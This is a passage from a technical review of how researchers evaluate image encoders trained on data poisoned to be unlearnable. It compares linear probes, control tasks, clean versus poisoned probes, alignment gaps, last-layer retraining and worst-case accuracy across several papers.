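Later papers use very different starting rates. *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* tried five rates between 0.1 and 2.0 for CIFAR and chose 1.0, which supports He and colleagues' choice for ordinary encoders. For SimSiam it uses 30.0, six times Wang and colleagues' rate. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) starts at 2.0 on CIFAR, and *VICReg* (2021), which introduces another way to train encoders without labels, starts at 0.02 on ImageNet. Part of the variation comes from batch size, since researchers commonly raise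 the rate in proportion to it. The last column below adjusts for this.

| Probe | Batch size | Starting rate | Rate per 256 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations*, SimSiam | 512 | 30.0 | 15 |
| He and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | 512 | 10.0 | 5 |
| *Self-Adaptive Training*, CIFAR | 512 | 2.0 | 1 |
| He and colleagues, CIFAR | 512 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
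| Chen and colleagues, ImageNet | 4,096 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| *VICReg*, ImageNet | 256 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Kolesnikov and colleagues, ImageNet | 2,048 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |

The highest adjusted rate is 1,200 times the lowest. Some of these rates may be poor choices, but differences in the size of the features could explain much of the range. A single rate probably wouldn't suit every poisoned encoder either.

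Researchers can avoid the problem by searching over learning rates or by using a method that doesn't need one. *Compressive Visual Representations* (2021) tries five rates between 0.05 and 0.4 and selects the best on a validation set, so the test images don't affect the choice. For most of their comparisons, Kolesnikov and colleagues compute the features once and fit the probe with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss to choose its steps. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, rescale each feature to mean zero and standard deviation one, then fit a standard logistic regression. Each of these approaches takes little time compared with the hours spent training the encoder.

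Under-training is unlikely to explain most of the 46.9-point drop that He and colleagues report for SimCLR, but it could affect smaller differences. They conclude that MoCo and BYOL are less vulnerable than SimCLR because the strongest contrastive poisons leave them at 55.1% and 56.9% accuracy, compared with 44.9% for SimCLR. With the same schedule, clean encoders of all three types reach 91.8% to 92.2%, so the schedule seems to suit all three when the data is clean. A search over learning rates on the poisoned encoders would show whether the gap of 10 to 12 points persists.

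### What a probe score means

A linear probe measures how well a linear rule can separate the classes using the encoder's features, not how much information the features contain. For example, an encoder with two features might give two cat images the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and two dog images the values (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The features determine the class of every image, since their product is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. But no straight line puts both cats on one side and both dogs on the other, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four images correctly.

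Alain and Bengio observed the same difference in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Yet the last block's features cannot contain more information about the photograph than the pixels do, because a layer can only transform or discard the information it receives. To explain why the error still falls, they compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same image file as hexadecimal codes. The codes contain at least as much information, but a person could not interpret them in time to escape from the lion.

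The 44.9% accuracy for a poisoned SimCLR encoder therefore shows that its features are poorly arranged for a linear classifier, but not that they have lost the content of the images.

Chance is also too low a baseline for a probe, because even an encoder with random weights produces somewhat useful features. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a probe on an untrained ResNet-18 scores 35.97% on CIFAR-10. Measured from that score, the poisoned SimCLR encoder retains about 16% of the normal gain from training, compared with about 43% when measured from chance (10%). The comparison is rough, since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained their probe on only 5,000 images and He and colleagues used 50,000. A probe on an untrained encoder would probably score higher with more images, which would make the remaining gain even smaller. Papers that report probe accuracy for poisoned encoders should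 ideally also report it for an untrained encoder probed in the same way.

### Stronger probes and control tasks

A more flexible classifier could find information that a linear probe misses. Kolesnikov and colleagues tested this by replacing the linear probe with a neural network that had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Accuracy rose only slightly and the ranking of the encoders hardly changed, so they concluded that a linear probe is adequate. This supports using linear probes on encoders trained on clean images, but a poison might scramble features in a way that a hidden layer could undo.

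A flexible probe may also learn the task itself instead of showing what the encoder has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure this for language models. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they assigned every distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Their measure, *selectivity*, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

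| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding the large hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so the larger probe's high score is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Considering selectivity can also change which features look better. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4).

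*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the design of these tasks, arguing that fixed random labels make them unlike natural language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best model is a pure memoriser. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the features, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule. Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, presents it as the way to tell whether a property is really encoded or the probe merely has a lot of capacity.

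The control task does not carry over directly to photographs. Words recur, so a memorised label can be correct on test sentences, but the test photographs are new images. With random labels for each photograph, every probe would score at chance on the test set. The control labels would have to depend on something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for language models. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state will succeed. Transplants from earlier in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position, and the paper trains control probes on labels that depend only on position. For class-wise poison, a similar control would add the patterns to images regardless of class and train a probe to predict which pattern each image carries. This would measure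 how easily a linear layer can detect the poison in the encoder's features.

Hewitt and Liang mainly warn against giving an encoder too much credit for a high score. In tests of unlearnable data, the more serious mistake is to treat a low score as proof that the encoder learned nothing. A linear probe has few weights and is tested on new images, so it protects fairly well against the first mistake, but it makes the second easier to make.

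### Nearest neighbours and fine-tuning

Nearest-neighbour scoring needs no probe training. The researcher finds the $k$ labelled images whose features are closest to those of a test image and predicts its class from their labels. *Multi-Mode Online Knowledge Distillation for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2023) reports this score beside a linear probe, using the best result among $k$ = 10, 20, 100 and 200. The method has no learning rate or schedule, so under-training cannot lower the score. It can also handle classes that no flat boundary separates. However, distances depend on all the features, so a few large features that respond to the poison could determine which images count as neighbours. A linear probe can learn to give those features little weight. Low scores on both tests are therefore stronger evidence of damage to the encoder than a low score on only one.

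Fine-tuning starts from the trained encoder and updates all of its weights along with the new classifier. Chen and colleagues compared it with linear probing on SimCLR encoders trained for 50 to 3,200 epochs, and found that the accuracies of the two methods were almost linearly correlated. For encoders trained on clean data, a linear probe therefore indicates how well fine-tuning will work, and it takes less compute.

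The relationship may not hold after poisoning. Fine-tuning on clean images can repair features that a linear probe leaves fixed, so the result depends more on the labelled images and less on the encoder. Fine-tuning on poisoned images could do further harm, because it trains the whole network on the poison with labels. Fine-tuning is closer to what many learners would do, but the frozen probe better shows how contrastive training on poisoned data affected the encoder.

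### Whether the perturbations are linearly separable

Papers on unlearnable data also use linear classifiers in a different test, which involves no encoder. The researcher subtracts each clean image from its poisoned version and trains a linear classifier to predict the image's label from the remaining perturbation. High accuracy means that the perturbations are *linearly separable* by class. The test requires the clean images, and the usual score is accuracy on the perturbations the classifier was trained on.

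High probe accuracy means that the encoder is useful and the poison has failed, whereas high accuracy on the perturbations alone means that the poison contains an easy shortcut to the label, which usually makes it more harmful to a supervised learner. Sample-wise error-minimising poison scores 100% on the perturbation test in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' results, but He and colleagues found that a SimCLR encoder trained on the same type of poison reaches 91.3% with a probe, half a percentage point below the clean encoder. SimCLR doesn't use labels in training, so the encoder isn't rewarded for learning a shortcut to them.

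Yu and colleagues made linear separability the leading explanation for how poisons disrupt supervised learning. Their hand-designed patterns worked, which shows that separability can be enough to ruin supervised training. This result does not establish whether a poison has to be separable to work.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed that a poison can work without being linearly separable. They fitted logistic regression to the perturbations of eleven poisons, using L-BFGS for 500 steps. Ten were almost perfectly separable, but accuracy on the autoregressive poison was 39.58%, lower than the 53.88% they got on clean CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-18 trained on the autoregressive poison still scored only 13.77% on clean test images, compared with 94.37% after clean training.

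Autoregressive poison gives each class a rule instead of a fixed pattern. Starting from random noise, the rule computes each value of the perturbation from neighbouring values, so two images of the same class get perturbations that look different but follow the same rule. A linear classifier has trouble detecting the rule because it gives each pixel position a fixed weight, whereas a convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and can detect the rule wherever it appears. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that a simple two-layer convolutional network separates these perturbations, and they suggest that effective poisons need to be easy for a network to recognise but need not be linearly separable.

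He and colleagues also found that contrastive poison against SimCLR is not linearly separable. This can be true only of the sample-wise version, since ten different class-wise patterns are always separable. The finding is not a second counterexample for supervised learning, because this poison targets the matching of views, not the labels.

The most direct use of linear classifiers so far is *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, a method published in January 2026 that needs no deep network to make its poison. The owner first trains a linear classifier $f$, without offsets, on the clean images. With $f$ fixed, the owner then chooses a perturbation $\delta$ for each image $x$ with label $y$ to minimise

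$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),u\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when $f$ can predict the label from the perturbation alone. The second term measures how far the prediction for $x-\delta$ is from the uniform distribution $u$, so it is small when $f$ cannot identify the class from the altered image. The paper sets $\lambda$ to 0.9, which gives the first term most of the weight. The owner releases $x-\delta$, and a network trained on these images tends to learn the link between the subtracted pattern and the label instead of the image content.

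Making the poison for CIFAR-10 takes about 40 seconds, compared with about 27 minutes for error-minimising poison and 11 hours for targeted adversarial poison in the same comparison. It lowers the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.70% to 2.11% on CIFAR-100. Four other architectures, all very different from a linear model, reach between 14.05% and 20.32% on CIFAR-10 when trained on the poison. This confirms that a linear shortcut can be enough to ruin a deep supervised network's accuracy on clean data.

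The paper also proposes that unlearnable data generally works by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. Its proxy for linearity is the drop in accuracy when every pixel of a test image moves by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, because this attack works better on networks that are close to linear. With half of the training images poisoned by the new method, a change of 1/255 lowers accuracy by 44.4 points, compared with 28.0 points for a network trained on the clean half alone. All eight poisons tested increased the drop.

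The evidence for this broader claim is weaker. A network trained on poisoned images learns to rely on faint patterns of at most 8/255, so it would probably be sensitive to other faint changes whether or not it had become more linear. Autoregressive poison caused one of the two largest extra drops at 1/255, about 25 points, although it is the poison whose perturbations a linear classifier cannot separate. If the proxy is right, a poison can make a network more linear without being linearly separable. But the same result would appear if the proxy measured only sensitivity to small changes.

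## Training the probe on clean or on poisoned data

A linear probe needs labelled training images of its own. For an encoder trained on poisoned images, the researcher can use either the clean originals or the poisoned copies. A *clean probe* learns from the originals and a *poisoned probe* from the copies. With $g_\delta$ for the frozen encoder and $h$ for the linear head on top of it, the two heads are

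$$h_{\text{clean}}\in\arg\min_h\sum_i\mathcal{L}\big(h(g_\delta(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

$$h_{\text{poisoned}}\in\arg\min_h\sum_i\mathcal{L}\big(h(g_\delta(x_i+\delta_i)),y_i\big)$$

The formulas differ only in the added perturbation $\delta_i$, and the researcher scores both heads on clean test images. A clean probe tests whether the poison damaged the encoder, so that the features of ordinary images no longer separate the classes. A poisoned probe tests whether a learner who holds only the released data can train a working classifier. Wang and colleagues include the poisoned probe in their definition of the data owner's goal, while He and colleagues judge their contrastive poison by a clean probe.

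### An example with two features

Suppose an encoder outputs two features and the task is to tell cats from dogs. On clean images, the first feature identifies the animal, so every cat has features (1, 0) and every dog has (−1, 0). The poison changes the first feature to 0 and sets the second according to the class, so poisoned cats have (0, 6) and poisoned dogs have (0, 2).

A head trained on the poisoned features can classify all of them correctly by labeling an image a cat if its second feature is above 4. The first feature never varies in this training data, so the head learns nothing about it. Clean images all have a second feature of 0, so the head labels every one a dog. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, it scores 50%, the same as guessing. A head trained on clean features uses the first feature and scores 100%.

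The table compares this encoder with two others. In all three cases, the poisoned head classifies every poisoned image correctly.

| Encoder | Clean cats, dogs | Poisoned cats, dogs | Clean head's accuracy | Poisoned head's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (0, 6), (0, 2) | 100% | 50% |
| Reversed | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (−1, 0), (1, 0) | 100% | 0% |
| Damaged | (0, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 6), (0, 2) | 50% | 50% |

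The reversed encoder is a simplified illustration of adversarial poison, which gives an image of a hen the features of an ostrich but leaves the label "hen". The damaged encoder gives the same output for every clean image, so no head can tell their classes apart.

A probe trained on clean data can distinguish the shifted encoder from the damaged one, but a probe trained on poisoned data scores 50% on both. If the clean probe scores low, the learner will almost certainly score low too. The clean probe trains on the same kind of features that the test uses, so a poisoned probe should rarely do better, apart from chance variation and poorly trained probes.

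As with early stopping, a validation set made of released images would not reveal the failure to the learner.

### Adversarial poison under the two probes

The choice between clean and poisoned data for training the probe matters most for adversarial poison. The table gives SimCLR accuracies on CIFAR-10, with results for probes trained on clean data from He and colleagues and results for probes trained on poisoned data from Wang and colleagues.

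| Poison | Clean probe | Poisoned probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Error-minimising | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| Adversarial | 81.5% | 48.4% targeted, 41.5% untargeted |
| Contrastive, crafted with SimCLR | 44.9% | 38.7% |

The two papers' results differ by 33 to 40 points for adversarial poison, but only by about 2 points for error-minimising poison and 6 for contrastive poison. The pattern is the same with MoCo and BYOL encoders, where the results for adversarial poison differ by 26 to 49 points. A reader would conclude from He and colleagues that contrastive learning largely defeats adversarial poison, and from Wang and colleagues that it does not.

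The papers differ in more than their probe data. He and colleagues do not say whether their adversarial poison was targeted, and the two groups may have used different poisoned images. Still, their encoder recipes are nearly the same, their clean scores are half a point apart, and both versions of the poison keep a supervised network's accuracy between 8% and 10%. A weaker copy of the poison is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it's possible, because a poison's strength against supervised learning need not match its strength against SimCLR.

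Wang and colleagues removed these other differences by fitting a clean and a poisoned probe to the same frozen SimCLR encoders, which they had trained on poisoned CIFAR-10. Contrastive poison was about equally effective under both probes. So were transferable unlearnable examples, a contrastive poison with an added term that groups the perturbations by class. The clean probe weakened all the poisons derived from supervised learning, including ordinary adversarial poison, the version crafted with several checkpoints, and the paper's own two augmented poisons.

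This confirms the direction of the difference between the papers but not its size, because the text of the comparison gives no figures for the improvement. In Wang and colleagues' main results, augmented poisons limit SimCLR to 52.4% and 39.1% accuracy when the probe is trained on poisoned data. It also means that part of this effect comes from the poisoned probe, and someone with clean labelled images could undo that part without retraining the encoder.

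Their explanation matches the example with two features. An encoder trained on a poison derived from supervised learning still extracts useful features from clean images, but these differ from the features it extracts from poisoned images, and a head fitted to one set does not work on the other. Contrastive poison interferes with the encoder's own training task, so the encoder does not extract useful features even from clean images.

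### Alignment and uniformity gaps

Wang and colleagues also measured how far apart the clean and poisoned features are, using two quantities that Wang and Isola introduced in 2020 to describe contrastive encoders. The encoder $g$ here scales every feature vector to length 1. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, with $x$ and $z$ drawn independently from it and $\pi$ and $\tau$ standing for random augmentations, the quantities are

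$$\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{x,\pi,\tau}\big[\|g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(x))\|_2^2\big]$$

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{D})=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x,z,\pi,\tau}\big[e^{-2\|g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(z))\|_2^2}\big]$$

*Alignment*, $\mathcal{A}$, is the average squared distance between the features of two views of the same image. It is 0 if the encoder always gives both views the same features, and 2 if their feature vectors are always at right angles. *Uniformity*, $\mathcal{U}$, measures how evenly the features of different images spread out. It is 0 if all images have the same features and approaches −4 as the features spread over a sphere with many dimensions. Low values of both are normally good, and computing them requires no labels.

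The *alignment gap* and *uniformity gap* compare the clean dataset $\mathcal{D}_c$ with its poisoned version $\mathcal{D}'_c$ under the same encoder:

$$\mathcal{AG}=\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c)-\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}'_c),\qquad \mathcal{UG}=\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{D}_c)-\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{D}'_c)$$

A positive alignment gap means the encoder matches views of poisoned images more closely than views of clean ones. A positive uniformity gap means the encoder bunches clean images together more than poisoned ones. Both are signs that the encoder partly uses the poison to do its training task.

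Wang and colleagues computed the gaps for SimCLR encoders trained on 16 poisons. Ten of the poisons left poisoned-probe accuracy above 86%, with gaps of at most 0.13. The other six lowered it to below 50%. The table shows those six and, for comparison, two of the ten ineffective ones.

| Poison | Alignment gap | Uniformity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 0.05 | 0.03 | 89.0% |
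| Hand-designed separable patterns | 0.08 | 0.00 | 90.6% |
| Adversarial, targeted | 0.18 | 0.44 | 48.4% |
| Adversarial, untargeted | 0.17 | 0.77 | 41.5% |
| Adversarial, several checkpoints | 0.24 | 0.25 | 37.3% |
| Contrastive | 0.55 | 0.87 | 38.7% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 0.30 | 0.76 | 48.1% |
| Contrastive and adversarial combined | 0.52 | 0.82 | 31.4% |

Across all 16 poisons, the correlation with accuracy is −0.82 for the alignment gap and −0.88 for the uniformity gap. These figures mostly reflect the difference between the ten ineffective poisons and the six effective ones. Among the six alone, the correlations calculated from the same numbers are −0.61 and −0.17, and six points are too few to conclude much from either. The gaps help to show whether a poison works against SimCLR, but they are a poor guide to which effective poison works best. For example, the adversarial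 poison crafted with several checkpoints has the smallest uniformity gap of the six but the second-lowest accuracy.

Changing one poison gradually gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues made four versions of their augmented error-minimising poison, varying only the strength of the augmentations.

| Augmentation strength | Alignment gap | Uniformity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 83.5% |
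| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 64.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 56.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 52.4% |

Here both gaps rise steadily as accuracy falls. Later in a SimCLR training run on this poison, the uniformity gap slowly shrank and accuracy slowly recovered, while the alignment gap stayed fairly stable.

He et al. found a similar mismatch in encoders trained on their contrastive poison. The cosine distance between two views of a poisoned image was always close to zero, while for clean images it could reach one, meaning the feature vectors were at right angles. The encoder had learned to match views by the perturbation and often failed to match them without it. The difference in alignment was larger for sample-wise than for class-wise poison, and sample-wise poison also damages SimCLR more.

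The gaps do not show whether an encoder is damaged. The accuracies they were correlated with come from probes trained on poisoned data, and such probes fail whenever clean and poisoned features differ enough, whatever the reason. Untargeted adversarial poison and transferable unlearnable examples have almost the same uniformity gap (0.77 and 0.76), but training the probe on clean data weakens the adversarial poison and has little effect on the transferable unlearnable examples.

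Small gaps do not guarantee that a poisoned probe will work either. In the two-feature example, the reversed encoder places clean and poisoned images at the same two points, but with the classes swapped. If the augmentations leave the encoder's features unchanged, both gaps are zero, yet the poisoned head gets every clean image wrong. This can happen because the gaps compare the overall shape of two sets of features, not the position of each class.

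### Clean probes on other datasets

In their main tests, He and colleagues train the clean probe on the unperturbed originals of the 50,000 poisoned images used to train the encoder. This works well for diagnosing the encoder, but few learners would have those originals. Someone with 50,000 clean labelled images could instead train a supervised network on them and reach about 95% accuracy.

A more realistic learner trains an encoder on scraped images and then uses it for a different task with a smaller labelled dataset. He et al. tested this with SimCLR encoders and contrastive poison. One of their probe datasets was STL-10, which has ten classes and only 5,000 labelled training images. The last column shows how much of the normal gain over chance remains under the sample-wise poison.

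| Encoder's data | Probe's data | No poison | Sample-wise poison | Class-wise poison | Gain kept, sample-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 44.9% | 68.0% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 47.2% | 16.7% | 28.7% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 78.2% | 43.1% | 58.4% | 49% |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100 | 69.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 69% |
| ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 59.9% | 62.9% | 80% |
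| ImageNet-100 | STL-10 | 82.0% | 67.8% | 71.6% | 80% |

Accuracy falls in every row, even though the probe's own data is always clean. The damage from contrastive poison therefore extends beyond the images and classes that the owner poisoned. The damage is much milder for the ImageNet-100 encoders, which remain fairly useful on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Some of their remaining accuracy would be there without any training, because an untrained encoder also scores well above chance. The comparison includes no untrained encoder, so it doesn't show how much.

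These tests cover only contrastive poison. The controlled comparison suggests that encoders trained on adversarial poison would transfer better, but it used CIFAR-10 alone.

### Retraining the last layer of a supervised network

A supervised network already has a head, trained together with the encoder on poisoned images. The network's ordinary test accuracy is therefore close to a poisoned-probe score and has the same ambiguity, because the network may have useful features that its head doesn't use.

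The head mostly relies on the poison. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* confirmed this for several poisons with the same kind of test that Wu and colleagues ran on one-pixel data. Clean images don't contain the perturbation, so they lack the main signal the head uses.

To test the encoders separately, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of eleven poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs and saved the network after every epoch. They then froze each saved encoder and replaced its head with a new one trained on 5,000 clean images, a random tenth of the original training set. This technique, deep feature reweighting, comes from research on *spurious correlations*, patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. The table gives the best result over all epochs, next to the accuracy of a network with its original head. A new head on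 an untrained ResNet-18 reaches 35.97% accuracy.

| Poison | Original head | Retrained head | Points above untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, targeted | 7.96% | 69.99% | 34.02 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03% | 66.79% | 30.82 |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 58.73% | 22.76 |
| Neural tangent | 40.78% | 57.12% | 21.15 |
| Four coloured blocks, class-wise | 10.32% | 48.09% | 12.12 |
| One-pixel | 15.35% | 47.70% | 11.73 |
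| Hand-designed separable patterns | 25.75% | 43.31% | 7.34 |
| Robust error-minimising | 26.86% | 41.02% | 5.05 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56% | 39.56% | 3.59 |
| One-pixel with error-minimising | 20.11% | 38.98% | 3.01 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49% | 34.09% | −1.88 |

(Neural tangent poison uses a theoretical approximation of network training to craft its perturbations, and the robust version of error-minimising poison aims to survive a common defence.)

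The original head's accuracy is a poor measure of feature quality. Adversarial poison gives the lowest accuracy with the original head and the highest with the retrained one. The encoder it produces resembles the reversed encoder in the example. Error-minimising poison damages the encoder far more, and all four poisons that use it in some form are at the bottom of the table.

When the network learns useful features also depends on the poison. With adversarial and neural tangent poison, the features kept improving throughout training, even while the network's ordinary accuracy stayed low. With autoregressive poison and class-wise random noise, useful features appeared in the first epochs and then deteriorated. For random noise, retraining the head may therefore add nothing to early stopping, which alone gave 66.58% accuracy in the 2022 peak-accuracy measurements. For adversarial poison, early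 stopping gave 57.30%, while retraining the head on the final network gave nearly 70%.

Taking the best of 60 saved networks slightly favours the poisoned encoders, because the untrained network is tested only once. Gains of 3 to 5 points are therefore weak evidence that a network learned anything useful, but gains of 20 to 34 points are too large to come from this selection.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also note that every poisoned encoder gives a lower test loss than the untrained one, even the encoder for class-wise error-minimising poison, which has lower accuracy than the untrained one. They take this as further evidence of learning. But the untrained encoder's loss is 2.379, and a classifier that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of only 2.303. The untrained encoder's head is right 36% of the time, so its loss can be that high only if it is often confident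 and wrong. The poisoned encoders may therefore have lower losses because their heads are less overconfident, not because their features are better.

The result for adversarial poison also holds for other architectures. Retrained heads reach 64.73% accuracy on VGG-16, 71.70% on GoogLeNet and 68.97% on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Results for other poisons vary more with the network. With autoregressive poison, the vision transformer gains 23 points over its untrained version and VGG-16 gains 1 point, while GoogLeNet loses 8. The vision transformer learned useful features from all eleven poisons, with gains of at least 7 points.

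On CIFAR-100, 5,000 clean images provide only 50 per class. Retraining the head on them still gives 44.37% accuracy for a network trained on adversarial poison and 47.41% for one trained on class-wise random noise, compared with 8.13% for an untrained network and 74.14% for a network trained normally on clean data. Accuracy is only 16.12% with sample-wise error-minimising poison. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the best result among the four poisons tested is 23.30%, compared with 78.92% after normal training.

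These results complicate Zhu and colleagues' explanation, which is based on mutual information. They estimated the mutual information between clean and poisoned features at 0.712 for a network trained on clean data, 0.675 with random noise, 0.640 with error-minimising poison and 0.587 with adversarial poison. Across the poisons they tested, larger reductions in mutual information generally went with larger losses of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Adversarial poison lowers mutual information more than error-minimising poison does, yet its encoder performs better when the last layer is retrained. The two findings are compatible because mutual information measures how closely the clean and poisoned features are related. Like the alignment and uniformity gaps, it can change a lot even when the clean features alone would still separate the classes.

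Last-layer retraining shows that a network learned something from poisoned images, but not that a learner with 5,000 clean images gains anything by using the poisoned ones. Showing that would require the clean-only control, a network trained from scratch on just those 5,000 images, which might well match or beat 70%. In He and colleagues' tests, the clean-only SimCLR encoder reached 70.6% with 5,000 images.

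### Would a learner have clean labelled images?

Wang and colleagues defend training the probe on poisoned data because a responsible owner poisons the data before releasing it, so an unauthorised collector has no clean images to train a probe on. They therefore consider a poison good enough for real use if it succeeds against a probe trained on poisoned data.

Later the same year, *BridgePure*, by the same first author (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), described a learner who has some clean images. These may be images from before the owner began poisoning, photos that other people took at a party, or pictures of an artist's work in a gallery. Public poisoning tools do not check who owns an image, so the learner can run the clean images through the tool and train a model on the pairs of clean and poisoned images to reverse the change.

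This method may need very few images. With 500 pairs of clean and poisoned images, it raised supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 23.79% to 93.64% for error-minimising poison and from 9.51% to 86.81% for targeted adversarial poison. Accuracy with clean data was 94.01%. On CIFAR-100, 500 pairs helped the learner more than adding 4,000 clean images to the training set. These results assume that the learner can use the same poisoning tool as the owner, whereas training a clean probe requires only clean images and their labels.

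*Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) takes a position in between. It assumes that a learner can find clean images of the same classes on public platforms or in its own collection, but allows the learner to use them only for evaluation, so the test measures what can be learned from the poisoned data. This restriction is odd, however, because a learner with clean labelled images would have no reason not to train on them.

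A learner's access to clean data probably depends on the kind of data. Clean photographs of cats, trucks and other common objects are easy to find and quick to label. At ten seconds per image, one person could label 5,000 in about 14 hours, so the assumption that a learner has no clean data is hard to defend for such classes. It is more plausible for data with few sources. In two examples from He and colleagues, a medical institution shares pathology slides and a weather service shares satellite images. A single owner of such data could poison most or all of what it releases. Even then, the owner has to keep every clean copy private indefinitely, because it cannot change the images it has already released. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues similarly note that published data must withstand future methods of attack as well as current ones.

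Clean images of other classes may not help much. In one test, *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) poisoned only the bird images in CIFAR-10. The trained network recognised almost no clean birds, although it had 45,000 clean images of the other nine classes and classified those classes about as well as before. Wang, Lu and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100 with hand-designed patterns, five pairs from each class they wanted to recover were enough to raise those classes above their normal accuracy. In face recognition each person is a class, so if someone poisons all their selfies, the clean images that matter are older photos they posted and friends' photos of them.

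## Worst-case accuracy across learning methods

A learner who gets poor results from one training method can try another, so a poison protects data only as well as it works against the most successful method. *Worst-case accuracy* is the highest clean test accuracy that any tested method reaches on the poisoned data. It is the worst case for the data owner, who wants it to be low. Wang and colleagues state the owner's goal in 2024 as

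$$\min_{\delta}\;\max\Big(\Pr\big[f_\delta(x)=y\big],\;\Pr\big[h_\delta(g_\delta(x))=y\big]\Big)$$

Here $f_\delta$ is a supervised network trained on the poisoned data, $g_\delta$ is a contrastive encoder trained on the same data, and $h_\delta$ is a poisoned probe on that encoder. The probabilities are for clean images $x$ with labels $y$. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) take the maximum over any number of learning methods, provided each works well on clean data. They note that an owner cannot optimise this maximum directly, because nobody can list every method a learner might use.

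### Maximum and average

Wang and colleagues tested supervised learning and four contrastive methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows most of their results, with an added column for the average of the five scores. AUE and AAP are their own augmented versions of error-minimising and adversarial poison.

| Poison | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
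| None | 95.5% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 95.5% |
| Contrastive, made with SimCLR | 94.5% | 38.7% | 69.3% | 79.5% | 29.2% | 62.2% | 94.5% |
| Contrastive, made with MoCo | 94.5% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 56.8% | 47.1% | 60.0% | 94.5% |
| Contrastive, made with BYOL | 11.0% | 39.3% | 32.7% | 41.8% | 37.9% | 32.5% | 41.8% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples, SimCLR | 10.6% | 48.1% | 71.2% | 79.5% | 39.0% | 49.7% | 79.5% |
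| Transferable unlearnable examples, SimSiam | 9.9% | 82.5% | 80.7% | 84.3% | 81.8% | 67.8% | 84.3% |
| Adversarial, targeted | 9.5% | 48.4% | 53.8% | 53.0% | 51.1% | 43.2% | 53.8% |
| Adversarial, several checkpoints | 2.3% | 37.3% | 35.8% | 42.8% | 36.7% | 31.0% | 42.8% |
| AUE | 18.9% | 52.4% | 57.0% | 58.2% | 34.5% | 44.2% | 58.6% |
| AAP, targeted | 9.2% | 39.1% | 40.4% | 43.3% | 42.1% | 34.8% | 43.3% |
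| AAP, untargeted | 29.7% | 32.3% | 23.2% | 35.5% | 34.1% | 31.0% | 35.5% |

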